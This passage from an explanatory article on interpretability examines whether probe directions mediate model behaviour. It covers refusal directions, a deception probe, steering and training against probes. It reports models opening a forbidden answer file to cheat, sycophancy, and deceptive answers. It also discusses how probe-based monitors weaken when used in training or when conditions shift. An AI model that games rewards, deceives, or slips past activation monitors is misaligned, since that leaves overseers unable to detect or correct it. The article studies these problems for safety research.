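These shares depend on the text as well as on the model. When Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences after each preference, the full stop became more important relative to the phrase before it. Swapping the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrase with no extra words, and 1.15 times the effect with 22 extra tokens.

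The result also depended heavily on how the direction was estimated. A test on Pythia-1.4B, a smaller model, compared several fitting methods by swapping the component along each fitted direction between reviews with opposite sentiment.

| Direction | Change in logit difference, templates | Change in logit difference, real reviews | Answers flipped, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on swaps, one dimension | 109.8% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
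| Trained on swaps, three dimensions | 110.2% | 35.9% | 39.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | 73.9% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

A researcher who had tested only the logistic regression probe would have attributed to sentiment less than a third of the logit difference and a sixth of the answers. Logistic regression mediated less of the behaviour than the swap-trained direction did, even though in GPT-2 Small it was the most accurate method at telling positive from negative words in ordinary web text, at 89% against 86% for the swap-trained direction.

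The three-dimensional subspace did as well as one dimension on the templates but worse on real reviews, probably because the extra dimensions fitted peculiarities of the templates. Trying to account for the rest of the behaviour by adding directions until the training score stopped rising would therefore not have explained more of what the model does on real text.

To set an upper limit for comparison, Tigges and colleagues also swapped the full outputs of the attention heads involved in the task at the words that carry sentiment, using film-review templates in GPT-2 Small. This lowered the logit difference by 75% and flipped 97% of answers. Swapping only the component along the sentiment direction lowered the logit difference by 54.8% and flipped 58.3% of answers. The direction thus accounted for about 73% of the full swap's effect on the logit difference and 60% of its effect on answers.

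They suggest that whatever their direction does not explain may come from parts of the network they missed, from codes spread over several components, or from self-repair. They suspect that "sentiment" would split into more specific features, in which case their direction may be the main axis shared by several. They also warn that anyone with small datasets and many settings to choose from may end up gaming their own measures.

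### A truth probe split into features

A partial effect can also mean that the direction itself is a mixture. The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues analysed does affect Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's answers, so they asked which parts of it are responsible. The sparse autoencoder that they used for this has two halves. An encoder turns an activation *h* into a long list of numbers, here 16,384, most of which are zero for any given input. A decoder multiplies each number *fᵢ* by its own fixed vector *dᵢ* and adds up the results. Training makes the sum match the activation as closely as possible while keeping most of the numbers at zero:

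*h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … (one term for each feature)*

Each feature *i* adds a term *fᵢdᵢ* to the activation *h*, where *fᵢ* is how active the feature is and *dᵢ* is its vector. A linear probe computes *w* · *h*, so the feature contributes *fᵢ*(*w* · *dᵢ*) to the probe's score. This contribution is large if the feature is strongly active and its vector lines up with *w*. To remove a feature, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted *fᵢdᵢ* from the activation and ran the remaining layers.

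Tiwari and colleagues gave the model factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They ranked its features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how steeply the model's answer depended on them. Shared features ranked high on both measures, while probe-only features ranked high only on alignment. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for probe-only features.

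They also removed the whole probe direction by projection, which flipped 18.1% of answers. Subtracting 16 shared features flipped 12.1%, which they describe as recovering two thirds of the direction's effect. This ratio isn't a share in the sense defined above, because each feature's vector lies only partly along the probe direction, so subtracting it also removes components that the projection leaves alone. That would explain why subtracting 54 shared features flipped 27% of answers, more than removing the whole direction did.

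Removing more features could also weaken the effect. It reached 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with 126, because the last features had been pushing the answer the other way. If some contributions are negative, a subset can have a larger effect than the full set. Vig and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 Small, where 10 of the 144 attention heads matched the effect of all of them and many of the others reduced it.

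The probe-only result depends partly on how the features are ranked. Ranking them by alignment with the probe ignores how active they are, and even a perfectly aligned feature contributes nothing if it is never active. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose the 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction. Only 3 of these were among the 16 best-aligned features. Much of what contributed to the probe's score on these inputs therefore also affected the model's answers, but the weights alone were a poor guide to which features did so.

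Removing the shared features seems to have made the model less likely to answer "True", whether or not the statement was true, so the features also did not act as a switch for honesty. In one test, removing them flipped 90 of the model's 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Most flips had to go in that direction because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but 12% of its "True" answers flipped, compared with 4% of its "False" answers.

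The share of answers flipped by removing the features varied by topic, from 24% for statements about Spanish translations to none for positive statements about classes of animals. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the model was too sure of the unaffected answers for a small edit to flip them. If so, the features would contribute equally across topics, but the model's margins would differ. If the model judges animal statements by other means, removing the features should barely change their margins. Measuring the change in margin for each topic would distinguish these explanations.

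A remainder can also come from the autoencoder. Tiwari and colleagues tried the same analysis on a probe for code that cheats on its tests, in another model, Qwen3-8B. The autoencoder's reconstruction accounted for only 26% of the probe's score. The other 74% came from the part of the activation it failed to reproduce, so removing features could hardly change the probe's predictions, regardless of how the model used the information.

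### Refusal, from one direction to several

At first, a single direction seemed to explain all of refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each, they found one direction whose removal mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga. The researchers chose each direction for its effect on the model's behaviour, so the results are much better evidence of mediation than a probe's accuracy would be.

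The experiments show that refusal depends on this direction, but not whether it also depends on others. In the third worked example, each of two directions scores 100% on a removal test.

A later paper, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), searched for other directions that affect refusal but are independent of the first, meaning that removing one barely changes how strongly the model represents the other. It found several whose effect was well above that of random vectors, though the effect declined with each new direction. The paper concludes that several independent mechanisms mediate refusal.

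Removing one mechanism had a clear effect, though it should have done little if the mechanisms were independent backups for one another. The result fits better with a model that refuses only when several signals together pass a threshold, since removing any one signal could bring the total below it. The search also selected directions for their effect on behaviour, so some may work through routes that are dormant on ordinary prompts, as Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2.

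Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, split the behaviour into stages. In three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, activations at the end of the user's instruction clustered mainly by whether the prompt was harmful, while those at the end of the whole input, after the markers that close the user's turn, clustered mainly by whether the model would refuse. Harmful prompts that the model accepted clustered with other harmful prompts at the first position and with other accepted prompts at the second.

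To test the difference causally, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless prompts, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change this to an affirmative answer such as "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction still gave "No". A "No" could be either a judgement or a refusal, but the change to "Certainly" is hard to explain if both directions carry the same information. The simplest account is that a judgement of harmfulness contributes to a decision to refuse, in which case each could explain all of the final behaviour even though they are different variables.

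The single direction also looks less complete when refusal covers more than harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. Some kinds involved harmful content, and others involved requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. They estimated each direction from only 32 prompts per class, so noise alone would lower these similarities somewhat.

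Removing the safety direction largely ended refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the other categories. An average over all requests would have hidden this difference. A direction estimated from all 11 categories together had a broad effect, so the categories also share a component.

The steering results looked much simpler. Whichever direction Joad and colleagues added, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until they refused nearly everything. The way they refused varied with the direction. With some directions the models pointed out that they were not human, and with others they cited the law or said they didn't understand. Someone who had only steered these models and counted refusals would have concluded that there was one direction. Joad and colleagues present their interventions as tests of whether a direction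 is relevant, and do not claim to have established mediation.

The part of a behaviour that a direction leaves unexplained may also differ between languages. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in multilingual models, measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along several refusal directions. In all three models, the separation had almost vanished by the third direction. For one group of languages, it was near zero even along the first. The study attributes this to a failure at an earlier stage, where the models did not represent the harm at all. These are measurements rather than interventions, but they suggest that a direction's effect may also be incomplete because it receives no information about harm on some inputs.

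### Wording that fits the evidence

A claim that a direction explains part of a behaviour should name the measure, the inputs, the edit and the comparison. "The direction explains 71% of the behaviour" leaves out most of this. Tigges and colleagues' ablation removed 71% of the logit difference, 38 percentage points of accuracy and 76% of the accuracy above chance, and each figure is correct. "The direction that mediates refusal" is also a stronger claim than "a direction that mediates refusal", and it requires a search for other directions.

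| Evidence | Wording that fits |
|---|---|
| A probe reads the concept, and nobody has intervened | "The concept is linearly decodable at this layer." |
| Removal lowers the margin by 71%, and random directions lower it by less than 1% | "On these inputs, removing the direction lowers the margin by 71%." |
| Removal has no effect, but restoring the direction alone brings the behaviour back | "The direction is enough for the behaviour here, but other routes are too." |
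| Removal ends the behaviour, but restoring the direction alone does not bring it back | "The behaviour needs this direction together with something else." |
| Removal has a full effect on one identifiable kind of input and none on others, including new inputs | "The model depends on the direction for inputs of this kind." |
| Swapping the component gives two thirds of the total effect, and changing everything else gives one third | "The direction mediates about two thirds of the concept's effect on this output." |
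| Swapping the component gives nearly the whole effect, changing everything else gives almost none, and a search on new inputs finds no other direction | "In this model and on this task, the direction mediates nearly all of the concept's effect." |

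## Steering and training on a probe direction

Researchers who mistake a direction that only correlates with a behaviour for one that mediates it will explain the behaviour wrongly, and if they then steer or train the model along that direction, they will change the wrong thing. They can't detect the mistake from the probe's score, because steering or training along the direction changes the score whether or not it changes the behaviour.

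### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, adversarial and causal failures of a proxy. All four can affect a probe.

Noise alone is enough to cause the regressional variant. If a score is the sum of the target and some error, selecting for a high score also selects for error. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, a candidate that scores 10 points above average is expected to be only 5 points above average on the target. Researchers who try every layer and report the most accurate probe face a mild form of this problem, because part of that probe's lead over the others is luck.

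In the extremal variant, the proxy tracks the target over the usual range but not beyond it. Steering with a vector twice as long as the activation pushes the network's activations to values where nobody has checked what the direction represents. The adversarial variant involves someone with other aims, such as a user who knows that a company screens activations with a probe and looks for requests that the probe misses.

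The causal variant is the most important one here. A proxy and a target may move together because one causes the other, or because something else causes both. Someone who changes the proxy directly may then leave the target alone, like a person turning a barometer's needle. In toy case B, for example, adding 5 to the coordinate that only the probe reads makes the probe report the concept on every input, but it changes none of the model's answers. In general, adding *α* times a unit vector *u* changes a linear model's score by

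*change from steering = α(g · u)*

where *g* is the gradient of the score. Along the probe's direction in case B, *g* · *u* is zero, so no value of *α* has any effect.

The causal variant can also occur when the direction does affect the output. Suppose a probe predicts whether a model's answer is correct by reading how certain the model is. Pushing activations towards certainty might well change what the model writes, but it would not supply facts the model lacks.

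### Detection and steering on 500 concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of reading and steering. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, and gave each method 144 training examples per concept. For detection, the methods had to separate texts that contained the concept from texts that did not, including some deliberately hard negatives that used a related word in a different sense.

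To test steering, the researchers added each method's vector to the activations while the model followed ordinary instructions. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2, separately for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each vector, chose the best one on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

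| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

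The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well. This fits the distinction between weight vectors and patterns, since a weight vector also has to cancel noise, and that part of it doesn't help with steering. Principal component analysis detected concepts poorly but steered about as well as the probe. Choosing sparse autoencoder features by their detection score raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse, as one would expect from Goodhart's law when selecting on the wrong measure.

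High detection scores were also weak evidence about the models, because a classifier that only counted the words in the text, without using any activations, reached 0.914. The directions may also partly reflect differences in writing style between two models, since GPT-4o mini wrote the training examples that contained the concept and the model under test wrote the others.

Researchers can also use a causal test to decide where to steer. Generative causal mediation, a method from 2026, measures how much each attention head contributes to the difference between two kinds of long response, such as verse and prose, and steers only the heads that contribute most. In tests on refusal, sycophancy and writing style, steering heads chosen this way worked better than steering heads chosen with probes.

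### Errors that a probe detects and steering does not correct

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to use a probe's information to correct wrong answers to medical exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of about 10,000 questions ten times. If at least six of the ten were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones overthinking, since the model could often answer the question but sometimes reasoned its way to a mistake.

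A probe on the last token of the response distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. Always choosing the more common class would give 66.7%, so the signal was weak. The paper's abstract reports 71.6% as the balanced accuracy, but the balanced accuracy, which counts both classes equally, was 62.3%. Overthinking was easier to distinguish from correct answers, with 81.5% accuracy.

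Liu then added fixed vectors to the residual stream in 29 configurations, which differed in the vector, its strength, the layers and the number of directions. None reliably raised accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. Steering with a vector matched to the error type changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4). Steering along the direction that all error types share, from wrong answers towards right ones, lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points.

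Steering did affect the model, changing between 38% and 56% of the answers in three conditions that Liu examined more closely. Steering along the shared direction or the overthinking direction made between 2 and 3.6 right answers wrong for every wrong answer it corrected. Projecting out the overthinking direction at layer 16 also lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas removing ten random directions, one at a time, raised it by 0.3 points on average. The model therefore seems to depend on something along this direction, unlike the model in case B. But it was wrong to assume that moving a wrong answer's activation towards the average for right answers would make the answer right.

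Liu suggests that the signal for overthinking overlaps with computation that the task needs, but acknowledges that the direction may be part of correct reasoning. The negative result applies to fixed linear pushes. A small non-linear network trained to edit the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. Each steering test had only about 20% power, so the conclusion rests on all 29 configurations together. These used the same questions and largely the same model, so they are weaker evidence than independent experiments would be.

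### A readable distinction that did not change bets

People tend to take more risk after a paper loss than after a settled one, which economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether Gemma 3 4B represents the difference between open and settled outcomes and uses it when making bets. They found a direction at layer 18 by taking the difference in average activations across 756 matched pairs of prompts. The direction also separated prompts about open outcomes from prompts about settled ones in held-out data, including pairs written by a different language model.

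The component along this direction at first seemed to predict the model's bets. When it was one standard deviation larger, the model wagered about 84 Swiss francs more, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. The difference fell to about 5 francs and was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the topic, the amount at stake and other features of the prompt, apparently because these features had driven both the component and the wager. Within matched pairs, the correlation between the change in the component and the change in the wager was 0.07.

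Steering also gave little evidence that the direction controlled risk-taking. If it did, reversing the sign of the steering should have reversed the effect, but steering at +50 raised the average wager by 7 francs and steering at −50 raised it by 12. At all five strengths tested, the median change was zero for both the wager and a separate rating of risk.

This null result is less informative because the positive control barely worked. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether an outcome was settled, it chose "realized" 14.0% of the time without steering, 19.8% at a steering strength of +100 and 12.0% at −100. Its accuracy stayed close to 50% throughout. The control used a slightly different direction, and some of its prompts repeated the instruction by mistake. Walsh and Barkett also steered only at the latest token, which may be the wrong place to affect a decision about risk.

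### Why successful steering does not show normal use

Even a large and reversible effect on the bets would not have shown that the model normally uses the direction. In a linear model, ablating a direction changes the score in proportion to the natural component, *h* · *u*, whereas steering changes it in proportion to *α*, which the researcher chooses. Suppose *g* · *u* is 2 and the natural component never exceeds 0.1. The direction then normally contributes at most 0.2 to the score, but steering with *α* = 10 adds 20. Steering can therefore have a large effect through a direction that the model hardly uses. This may be one reason why the directions in the necessity-check post on LessWrong all steered their behaviours but had inconsistent effects when removed.

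Keeping *α* within the component's natural range limits this exaggeration and the risk of opening a dormant route. Researchers still need to show that natural differences along the direction lead to differences in behaviour, as Walsh and Barkett tried to do with their matched pairs. None of this matters to someone who only wants to control the output, although AxBench suggests trying prompting first.

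### Training with a toxicity probe

Steering changes activations during a single run, whereas training changes the network's weights. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried two ways of using a probe to train Gemma-3-1B, a small model that had not been trained to avoid toxic replies. Their probes were logistic regressions on layer 20 activations, averaged over the tokens of a response.

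In the first method, the researchers used the probe to rank replies. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and the researchers labelled the one with the lowest probe score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones. For comparison, they trained another model on rankings from a classifier that read only the text. They then checked whether probes could still detect toxicity in each trained model.

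| What ranked the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of probes not used in training | AUROC of newly fitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. Training with each of the three rankings reduced this share. Toxicity remained easier to read after training with probes than after training with the text classifier, which Wehner and Fritz had not expected. They suggest that learning to prefer low-scoring replies encourages the model to keep the features the probe reads, but they did not test this explanation.

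The experiment is small, with one training run per condition and 100 test prompts. A toxicity rate of 14% on 100 prompts has a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 7 points, so the difference between 11% and 14% could easily be due to chance. The text classifier also had an advantage, because the researchers used it to score the final replies.

The second method fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's output to the training loss as a penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, while fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 35%. After training with the penalty, the probes used for it were slightly less accurate than after ordinary fine-tuning, but newly fitted probes had AUROCs of at least 0.957.

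Penalising a probe's score can lower the score without removing the behaviour. Researchers therefore have to measure the behaviour separately, as Wehner and Fritz did with a text classifier.

### Goodfire's work on internal signals

Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, has made training on internal signals a central part of its research. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* reports that using probes as rewards in reinforcement learning reduced hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) without unwanted side effects, and that the probe still worked as a monitor afterwards. According to Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the reward probe read a frozen copy of the original model instead of the model in training.

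*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) separates two aims. One is to stop a model from expressing a concept, for example by writing harmful content. The other is to stop it from relying on a concept, such as an applicant's gender when it scores a résumé. Reliance is close to mediation because it concerns whether changing the concept would change the answer. A model can represent gender without relying on it, and it has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it.

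To reduce reliance, Fel and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss. One version is

*penalty = average of [(g · v)(h · v)]²*

where *v* is a unit vector for the concept. In a linear model, the product inside the brackets is the size of the change that ablating *v* would cause. Training with this penalty therefore pushes the effect of an ablation towards zero.

The researchers tested several such penalties on photographs of birds placed on land or water backgrounds. In the 2,066 training images, every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land. The two labels were therefore perfectly aliased, and nothing in them favoured the bird over the background. The researchers obtained the background direction from a separate set in which 64 birds each appeared on both backgrounds. They scored each network by its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.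 This accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training, and between 93% and 97.7% when they trained the whole network with the penalties applied at its last layer.

The choice of direction mattered more than the choice of penalty when only the final classifier was trained. The difference of means gave about 90% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the direction of a logistic regression probe fitted to the same balanced images. Toy case B shows why a good detector can be a poor choice here. A penalty along the probe's direction would be zero from the start and leave the model unchanged, while a penalty along the pattern would change it.

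Fel and colleagues also tried a more realistic problem, detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a drain, which is visible in the image, so a classifier can learn to recognise the drain instead. Ordinary training reached 33.3% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 56.0% for training on balanced data. The penalties closed most of this gap. Each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points.

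For language models, they studied a stage of training that makes OLMo 3 more sycophantic, measuring how often the model abandons its answer to a factual question when a user objects. A language model judged less than 1% of the training replies to be sycophantic, which left little to filter out. Removing 30,000 pairs of replies that a probe had flagged helped only slightly. The penalty given above kept sycophancy near its earlier level in the seven-billion-parameter model while preserving most of the improvement on other benchmarks. It also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, but other versions of the penalty did not. After training, the original sycophancy direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, though a newly fitted linear probe still separated the classes perfectly.

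The paper's experiments on cheating penalise expression instead of reliance. Booth's TIME report, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes one in which models solved maths puzzles with access to a file of answers they had been told not to open. They learned to open it almost every time under ordinary reinforcement learning, but almost never did when training included a penalty from a probe that detects cheating. On later chess problems, the model trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the model trained with it. Fel and colleagues found that some ways of applying such a penalty made the original probe much less reliable even though the cheating had stopped, and that fitting a new linear probe restored detection.

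### The dispute over training on internal signals

Critics worry that a probe used in training can no longer serve as a monitor. Wehner and Fritz note that such training has been called "The Most Forbidden Technique", and Goodfire acknowledges that naive versions make the probe ineffective. A wider concern is that developers who want to use interpretability as a final check on a trained model weaken that check if they train on the same tools, because it is no longer independent of the training.

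Two student projects at Stanford illustrate the risk on a small scale. Carneiro's *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?* added an activation direction to the reward in reinforcement learning on sycophancy. The activations' component along that direction fell by more than one standard deviation, but a language model's ratings of sycophancy did not change significantly. Carneiro stresses that the effects were small and came from one model and one task. Yeung and Ramaswamy's *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026) trained a probe that identified correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly in a model with half a billion parameters. When the probe was added to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

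Supporters answer that the outcome depends on how developers use the probe. They also argue that developers can use internal signals to address problems that outputs and training data don't reveal, such as dishonesty or the sycophancy in OLMo 3. Goodfire proposes keeping the final check independent by training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another. This would help only if the two sets fail in different ways, and probes for the same concept may fail in the same ways if they are fitted to similar data.

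The frozen copy is the most disputed design. *AI 177 Part 2 Wish You Were Here*, a LessWrong post, objects that the experiment probably did not apply enough optimisation pressure to cause a serious problem. A reply on the same page explains that the trained model can affect the reward only through the text it writes, because a different, frozen model produces the activations that the probe reads. On this view, developers can over-optimise the reward, but only as they can any classifier of outputs. This answers the worry that training will directly reshape the monitored activations, but the classifier could still be wrong about some texts.

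Fitting a new probe after training is also a less complete remedy than it appears from the AUROCs, because it requires correctly labelled examples of the behaviour in the trained model. Researchers could label examples of toxicity and of opening a forbidden file by checking the text or the model's actions. They may not have such examples for deception that nobody has noticed, which is where a monitor would be most valuable.

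The published results do not justify a general ban on training on a probe direction, or general confidence in it. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method, and Booth reports that the models tested were roughly 1/300th the size of the largest current systems. The experiments do show that a behaviour and a probe's ability to detect it can change separately during training, so the two should be measured separately.

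### Whether a monitor needs a mediator

A probe may be useful as a monitor even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe reads. Liu's medical study partly supports this. The steering vectors did not correct errors, but a probe for correct answers could help decide which answers to withhold. On the test questions, withholding the 40% of answers that the probe rated lowest raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. The probe's AUROC was 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best of five other uncertainty measures that needed only a single model run.

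Liu's probe also performed worse when conditions changed. Its AUROC was 0.716 on held-out answers like those it was trained on, which were half right and half wrong and which the model had generated with a lot of randomness. The test answers had a natural mix of right and wrong and were generated with much less randomness. A mediator might have lost less performance, but Liu did not compare the probe with one.

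Whether a mediator is the better thing to read depends partly on what the monitor is for. In case B, the model reads the noisy first coordinate and ignores the clean copy in the second:

| What the monitor reads | How often it is right about the concept | How often it predicts the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate, the mediator | 84% | 100% |
| Second coordinate, the unused copy | 100% | 84% |

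A probe should read the copy to detect whether the input contains the concept, and the mediator to predict what the model will do. A lie detector could be meant for either purpose, since its user may want to know whether a statement is false or whether the model is about to deceive someone.

Now suppose conditions change and the second coordinate becomes random noise. A monitor that reads it drops to 50% accuracy on both tasks, while the mediator still predicts every answer. This is the main argument for preferring mediators, which are part of the process that produces the behaviour. A correlate only accompanies the behaviour, which can continue after the link between them breaks.

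But a causal link established on old inputs may also fail on new ones. The behaviour may arise by another route, which could happen with refusal, since researchers have found several refusal directions. Or later layers may respond differently to the same component. In case B, if the model began to output the opposite sign, a monitor on the first coordinate would be wrong about every answer, even though that coordinate would still be the only mediator.

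Reading the activations after the relevant routes have joined can avoid the first of these problems. Suppose either of two directions in the middle layers can trigger a refusal, and both change the same component near the output. A monitor on one of the middle directions misses refusals triggered by the other, but a monitor on the later component catches both kinds. So would a monitor on a copy of that component that the model doesn't use. However, monitoring this late gives a warning only after the model's response has been determined.
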